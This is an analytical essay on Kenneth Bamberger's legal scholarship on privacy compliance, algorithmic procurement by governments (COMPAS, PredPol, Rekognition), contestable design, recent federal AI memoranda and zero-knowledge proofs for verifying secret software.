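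Waldman (2020) made a harsher argument in *Privacy Law's False Promise*, this time drawing on interviews with engineers, privacy professionals and executives at compliance vendors, as well as product demonstrations and industry webinars. He argued that the legal vagueness Bamberger and Mulligan saw as useful lets a company's own compliance staff decide what the law means, and they tend to see their task as keeping the company out of lawsuits and investigations. They set up training, audits and paper trails. As these become common, judges and regulators start to accept them as proof that a company has obeyed the law, whether or not they protect anyone. Clearer rules don't solve the problem if they only demand procedures, because software can produce the records.

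Waldman took this theory from the sociologist Lauren Edelman, who had studied how employers' policies and training came to stand in for real progress against discrimination. Bamberger knew the danger because he had relied on similar research about employers in 2006. But in 2013 he and Mulligan cited a book Edelman had co-edited to support a more hopeful point, that unclear rules can make companies pay more attention to the law.

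Bamberger and Mulligan disagree with Waldman mostly about whom privacy staff answer to. They describe privacy officers who bring outside demands into the company, while Waldman describes compliance staff who turn those demands into something the company can accept. Both kinds surely exist, but more interviews probably won't show which is more common, because people in either position would describe themselves as protecting privacy. Comparing what companies' products collected before and after they built a privacy program would help more.

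### What the GDPR changed

The European interviews ended in 2012, and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) replaced the old directive in 2018. It dropped the general duty to notify regulators of data processing, which had taken up much of French privacy officers' attention. It also made many organizations appoint an independent data protection officer, as Germany already did. These changes moved French and Spanish law toward the German model. If Bamberger and Mulligan are right, privacy officers in both countries should have gained influence, at least where outside pressure grew too. The two scholars expected rapid hiring and cited an estimate that Europe would need 20,000 new privacy officers within three years.

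Hiring alone wouldn't confirm Bamberger and Mulligan's theory, since a company can appoint a privacy officer and ignore that person. The recruiting firm Spencer Stuart reports in *The Chief Privacy Officer's New Priorities* (2025) that companies increasingly want privacy leaders who are less narrowly specialized. This fits their picture of the privacy officer as a strategist, but it is weak support. Spencer Stuart makes its money by finding executives, and it relied on its client work and on interviews with companies' top lawyers and several leading privacy professionals. Like the earlier evidence, the report leaves a gap between what leaders say and what ordinary companies do.

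### Can customers buy privacy?

Bamberger's later work on markets looked more directly at what products do. In "Can You Pay for Privacy?" (2020), he, the computer scientist Serge Egelman and three co-authors asked whether paid apps offer better privacy than their free versions. They examined 5,877 Android apps that came in both versions, using a tool that detects which sensitive data an app reads and where it sends that data. The paid version often behaved like the free one, and buyers had no obvious way to tell when it was better. The team also surveyed 1,000 app users, who were more likely to expect good privacy practices from the paid version.

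Competition may not help much either, so Bamberger and Corren called for direct legal limits in "Untangling Privacy and Competition". Bamberger now puts more weight on firm limits than he did in 2011, when he and Mulligan worried that new privacy laws would take away regulators' flexibility. But they had also warned against relying too heavily on customers' consent, and the app study supports that warning, because people can't choose the more private app if they can't tell which one it is.

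## How does he think governments should adopt machine learning?

Governments often know as little about the software they buy as people know about the apps on their phones. Bamberger and Mulligan came to this problem through their broader work on how governments regulate by shaping technology. In the mid-1990s, Congress required telecommunications networks to give police access to certain user information. In *Public Law Norms for "Governance-by-Design"*, Bamberger and Mulligan (2018) treat this as Congress's first experiment with regulating through technology.

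*Saving Governance-By-Design* (Mulligan and Bamberger, 2018) uses "governance-by-design" to mean the deliberate use of technology to build in values such as privacy or security. It works differently from an ordinary rule. A driver can break a speed limit in an emergency, and a police officer can decide not to enforce it, but neither has that choice if the car can't exceed 65 miles an hour.

They thought such fixes were often too broad and too hard to adjust when circumstances changed. A design might also serve one value and ignore the rest, because the agencies, courts and legislators involved seldom had the technical knowledge to foresee its other effects. People often made these decisions in private, or in ways that made a political choice look like a technical necessity.

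To guard against those dangers, they propose that governments lock as little as possible into the technology, give priority to human and public rights, equip regulators with technical expertise and broad enough authority, and keep policymaking public. This advice is sensible but general. For example, giving priority to rights doesn't settle a dispute over encryption if one side is defending private messages and the other wants to protect victims of crime.

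### A risk score that nobody could explain

A government can also regulate through design without meaning to, by buying a product. *Procurement as Policy* (Mulligan and Bamberger, 2019) opens with the case of Eric Loomis. A Wisconsin court sentenced him after seeing his score from COMPAS, a program sold by Northpointe that estimates how likely someone is to commit another crime. Loomis challenged its use of gender, among other things, in the state's highest court, which allowed judges to keep using the scores if they received written warnings about the program's limits.

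When Loomis asked the US Supreme Court to hear his case in 2017, the Solicitor General urged it not to. He accepted that the use of gender in such scores raised "a serious constitutional question", but said this was a poor case for answering it because "it is unclear how COMPAS accounts for gender." The Court declined to hear the case. The Regulatory Review's *Procuring the Algorithmic State With Better Policy Analysis* attributes the admission about gender to Wisconsin, but the state said that the program assessed men and women in the same way and then compared each person with others of the same gender.

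If women reoffend less often than men with similar records, a program that ignores gender will overstate their risk. But a program that accounts for gender treats people differently because of it, which the Constitution restricts. Mulligan and Bamberger found no sign that Wisconsin had ever weighed these two problems. They reasonably inferred from the lack of records that the state had left the decision to Northpointe.

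They argue that the problem is widespread, citing a study in which the law professors Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman sent public-records requests about six algorithmic programs to 42 agencies in 23 states. Only one jurisdiction, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, supplied both its algorithm and the details of how it was developed. Most of the agencies had no record of what problem the program was supposed to solve or how they would measure success.

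Some agencies refused to answer because of trade secrets or a fear that people would game the system, so a failed request doesn't always mean that officials knew nothing. Mulligan and Bamberger go further than the study allows when they write that governments "play no role in setting important policy," though an agency that can't say what a program is for has not thought hard about its design.

### Five design choices that set policy

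The choice of what a system optimizes can determine who comes under suspicion. In 2002 the US Department of Agriculture used a program to look for food-stamp fraud and, based on its results, barred several grocery stores that served East African Muslims. The program had flagged large purchases made minutes apart and totals in even dollars. A reporter found innocent explanations: women often shopped together, families without cars bought a lot at once, sometimes a whole goat, and customers ordered meat by the dollar instead of the pound. The system's designers had assumed that fraud looked the same in every community. For Mulligan and Bamberger, choosing between one model for everyone and separate models for different groups is a policy decision.

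Designers must also choose a target variable, which is what the system predicts. Nobody can observe every crime that a released prisoner commits, so risk tools usually predict rearrest. But police are more likely to arrest people in some neighborhoods than in others for the same conduct. A tool that predicts arrests accurately can therefore perpetuate past discrimination.

Choosing a type of model means adopting a theory of how the world works. PredPol, a program that dozens of police departments adopted to predict where crime would occur, borrowed its mathematics from the study of earthquakes. It divided crimes into background events and "aftershocks" set off by an earlier crime. Earthquake aftershocks become rarer with time and distance, but crimes do not necessarily follow that pattern. Victims also decide whether to report a crime, so the data may miss many of the supposed aftershocks.

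Training data, the examples from which a system derives its rules, may describe the wrong people. A study for California's prison system found that the COMPAS data on the state's inmates left out eight groups with potentially greater needs, including some with mental health classifications. Much of the data came from offenders' own accounts. Wisconsin had received a report stressing the need to test the tool on its own population, but had not done so when the court sentenced Loomis.

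Finally, someone has to decide how officials will use the output. Amazon's face-recognition service, Rekognition, had a default confidence threshold of 80 percent. Researchers at the American Civil Liberties Union found that at that setting it wrongly matched 28 members of Congress with people in a database of arrests. Amazon's own guide recommended 99 percent for many police uses. A higher threshold produces fewer false matches but misses more real ones, and a police department can't determine from the data which mistake is worse.

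These examples support the claim that design involves policy better than they show what is new about machine learning. Mulligan and Bamberger worry most about systems that keep changing as they run, so that policy changes without anyone deciding to change it. But they acknowledge in a footnote that many criminal-justice tools are ordinary statistical formulas that have been around for decades. Most of their examples would be just as troubling if the software learned nothing after its sale.

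### Which choices need public reasons?

Mulligan and Bamberger would require a reasoned decision on the record if a design choice limits what officials can later decide about people's rights or duties, especially if it involves a value judgment that neither the statute nor technical knowledge settles. They don't want a public debate over every purchase, because some systems, such as those that monitor an agency's computer security or track its supplies, mostly concern internal management.

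Their best precedent is *Pickus v. United States Board of Parole* (1974), a federal appeals case about a paper version of a risk score. The board used a table to set how many months a prisoner would serve, based on six levels of offense and four levels of a "salient factor score" that officials calculated mechanically. The board called the table a general statement of policy, but the court held that it affected parole decisions so much in practice that the public should have had a chance to comment before the board adopted it.

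They also cite a 1996 case in which a regulation required suitable fencing for dangerous animals and an agency's internal memo set a minimum height of eight feet. Judge Richard Posner thought that an agency that turns a general standard into a number is usually making a new choice rather than interpreting the standard. The cutoff between "medium" and "high" risk is also this kind of number.

Courts have applied arbitrary-and-capricious review, the test of whether an agency gave adequate reasons, to technical choices. In a case about carbon monoxide monitors in mines, judges sent a decision back because the agency had considered how often the monitors would miss a danger but had ignored false alarms. Mulligan and Bamberger would expect agencies to give similar reasons for a system's goal, data and model, and for the way staff use it. Explaining how the software reached a result wouldn't be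 enough, because an agency can describe a formula accurately without justifying it.

The choice of a fairness measure shows why. The news organization ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly labeled Black defendants high-risk more often than white ones. Northpointe replied that its scores were equally accurate for both groups. Both claims can be true when rearrest rates differ between the groups. Suppose police later rearrest 60 percent of the people a tool labels high-risk in each group, and the tool catches 60 percent of future rearrests in each. If police rearrest 50 of every 100 people in one group and 20 of every 100 in the other, the tool wrongly labels 20 of the 50 who are not rearrested in the first group and 8 of the 80 in the second. More data won't remove the conflict, so somebody has to choose which kind of equality matters more. Mulligan and Bamberger think a public body should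 make that choice, and that none seems to have examined the question carefully in the case of COMPAS.

### Experts, assessments and contestable design

Few agencies could do this work alone, so Mulligan and Bamberger propose a central pool of technical experts. The pool could develop standard questions about algorithms and lend people to agencies that need help. They based the idea on two federal teams from the Obama years. The US Digital Service, in the Executive Office of the President, brought in engineers and designers for temporary tours of duty. 18F, in the General Services Administration, built software with agencies and wrote guides for them.

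Experts are of little use if the government doesn't give them access to information about its systems. New York City had set up a task force to recommend how to review its automated systems, but in April 2019 two task force members testified that the city had not yet identified any of those systems to them.

Agencies would also write algorithmic impact assessments, which describe a system's design choices and their likely effects. Mulligan and Bamberger had shown in an earlier study how uneven privacy assessments can be, so they insist that experts take part and that agencies publish the results. To help the public respond, agencies could offer simulations in which people try different definitions of fairness and see who gains or loses.

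Mulligan and Bamberger's most original remedy is "contestable design", which would let staff question and adjust a system while they use it. Part of this is exposing the values built into the software. HunchLab, another policing program, let each community decide how much weight to give preventing a murder compared with a burglary. Similarly, Mulligan and Bamberger would make police choose Rekognition's threshold instead of accepting a default.

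Bamberger also thinks systems should be designed to keep people paying attention. Radiologists who used software to read mammograms looked closely at the images it marked as suspicious and caught many of the false alarms. They rarely looked closely at images marked as normal, so they missed nearly all the cancers the software had failed to detect. Better designs might show how uncertain a result is, or occasionally hand a task back to a person to keep them alert.

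Bamberger also thinks governments should keep disputed values open to challenge. If officials disagree about what fairness requires, the software should let them revisit the definition. This contestable design would let their disagreement change the system itself, whereas ordinary explanations and appeals come after the system has produced its answer.

Letting officers change a threshold on the job is hard to reconcile with the demand for public decisions, because an officer could override a threshold the agency had debated publicly. Mulligan and Bamberger cite research in which probation officers adjusted the criteria in a risk tool until it gave the score they thought right. They present this as resistance to rigid rules, but it could equally be a way for officials to hide their own preferences. A workable system would probably need limits on who can change what, and a record of each change.

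### Would the proposal work?

Mulligan and Bamberger concede that one-off reviews are expensive and slow, and they propose sharing experts and standard methods across agencies. That should help, but they don't estimate what a full review would cost or how long it would take. Government purchasing is already slow, and more delay does harm if the new system would make fewer mistakes than the officials it replaces.

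Courts are also unlikely to treat a purchase as policy. The APA exempts matters of agency management and contracts from its public-comment requirement, and usually only a losing bidder can challenge a contract. The Internal Revenue Service has said that its predictive modeling is internal enforcement policy that needs no public feedback. Mulligan and Bamberger reply that courts look at an action's practical effect, as in *Pickus*, and that arbitrary-and-capricious review applies beyond formal rulemaking. But in the cases they rely on for this, agencies had written the guidelines, memos or models themselves, and none concerned the purchase of a vendor's software.

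A court might be more willing to act when an agency uses the software against someone. A person who lost a benefit could argue, without challenging the contract, that the agency had given no adequate reason for relying on the score. That argument doesn't depend on Chevron, so it still holds after *Loper Bright*. But it would come only after the agency had paid for the system and applied it to many people.

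The biggest legal gap in *Procurement as Policy* is that the federal APA doesn't govern states, cities or courts. It could not have helped Loomis, and it doesn't apply to the local police departments that bought PredPol. Of the main examples, only the food-stamp case depended on a federal agency's decision. States have their own administrative procedure laws, which often resemble the federal one, but a proposal for local government would have to address each state's law separately. For state and local bodies, the paper is more persuasive as an account of good government than of what judges would enforce.

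### City purchases and federal rules

Later research on cities suggests that reforming the formal purchasing process would not be enough. For *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2025), Johnson, Silva and colleagues interviewed 19 employees in seven cities between December 2023 and June 2024. Five of the cities couldn't build their own AI systems and depended on vendors. Employees could often get free or cheap AI tools without the usual checks, because those checks applied only above a certain price.

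Even a free tool can matter, since an employee might use a free chatbot to help decide a case. If the safeguards apply only to formal purchases, as much of Mulligan and Bamberger's proposal assumes, they will miss such tools. Johnson and colleagues also found that cities had little leverage over AI vendors and knew less than the vendors did about the products. Some cities had begun to add questions about AI to their purchasing process. The sample was small and leaned toward large cities, so smaller cities may well be in a worse position.

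The federal teams that Mulligan and Bamberger took as models did not last in that form. In January 2025, President Trump renamed the US Digital Service the US DOGE Service and gave it a new role in his cost-cutting program. The General Services Administration closed 18F that March. These changes don't show that shared expertise was a bad idea, but a president can easily end a team that exists at his discretion. A lasting version would probably need a statute and its own budget.

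Some of their other ideas have counterparts in current federal rules. In April 2025 the White House's Office of Management and Budget replaced the Biden administration's memoranda on AI with two new ones. The memorandum on using AI covers "high-impact" systems, broadly those that provide a main basis for decisions that seriously affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system before they use it, assess its likely impact, monitor it and give people a way to appeal. Under the purchasing memorandum, agencies are to involve different kinds of specialists and avoid becoming dependent on one vendor.

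The White House memoranda are closer to a policymaking approach than what Mulligan and Bamberger described in 2019. But others were already advocating impact assessments then, so the overlap is not evidence that the two influenced the rules. The memoranda also don't require agencies to publish the assessments, which Mulligan and Bamberger thought essential. Officials can waive the safeguards, and the public generally can't sue to enforce a White House memorandum.

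In December 2025 the budget office issued another memorandum, this one on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. It carried out President Trump's order that agencies buy only models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. The White House openly treated a vendor's design choices as matters of public policy. But it dictated the values to agencies, and people can disagree about what counts as neutral, just as they can about what counts as fair.

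### Checking secret software without seeing the code

Even an agency that wants outside scrutiny may have a good reason to keep its software secret. If the tax authorities published how they choose returns to audit, cheats would learn how to avoid being audited. *Verification Dilemmas in Law and the Promise of Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Bamberger, Canetti and colleagues, 2022) suggests a way to check a claim about secret software without revealing the code.

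They illustrate the danger with a program that New York City's medical examiner used to analyze mixtures of DNA from crime scenes. State regulators approved it, and it came into use in criminal cases in 2011. The office refused to show defense lawyers the code until a federal judge ordered it to in 2016. A defense expert then found an undisclosed function that sometimes discarded data, and argued that someone had added it after the approval. This potentially cast doubt on thousands of cases. Bamberger and colleagues think the office had no good reason for secrecy and should have disclosed the code. But the same thing could happen with software that does need to stay secret, and people might never notice.

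Bamberger and colleagues use a story to explain how a zero-knowledge proof works. A man boasts that he can tell at a glance how many needles are on a pine tree. His friend, a mathematician, secretly pulls off a handful and asks how many are missing. If he has the ability, he can compare the tree before and after and give the right number. If he is bluffing and the handful is equally likely to hold any number from 1 to 100, he has a 1 in 100 chance of guessing correctly. His chance of guessing correctly in three independent rounds is one in a million. The mathematician becomes convinced without learning how many needles are on the tree, because he tells her only the number missing, which she can count in her own hand.

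For software, one method uses the digital equivalent of locked boxes. The agency puts each piece of its secret into a box and hands the boxes to a checker. The agency can no longer change the contents, and the checker can't read them. But the checker can combine two boxes into a new one that holds the result of a simple calculation on their contents. Any computer program can be broken down into such calculations, so the checker can run a whole test by combining boxes repeatedly, without opening any of them. The agency then supplies the key to only the last box, which contains a 1 if the secret passes and a 0 if it fails.

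In a case like New York's, the agency could lock up the approved version of its program and later prove that this version, applied to the defendant's DNA data, produced the result that prosecutors showed the court. The proof would fail if someone had since altered the program in a way that changed the result. In a follow-up paper, *Using Zero-Knowledge to Reconcile Law Enforcement Secrecy and Fair Trial Rights* (Bitan, Canetti and colleagues, 2022), three of Bamberger's co-authors and another researcher built a working prototype for checking claims about hidden police software.

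Some trust is still necessary. Someone has to make sure that the program and data in the boxes are the real ones, and a proof that the approved program ran doesn't show that the regulators were right to approve it. A proof also tests only the claim someone chose to test. Northpointe might have used one to show that COMPAS treated gender exactly as Wisconsin said, but Wisconsin would still have had to decide whether that treatment was acceptable.
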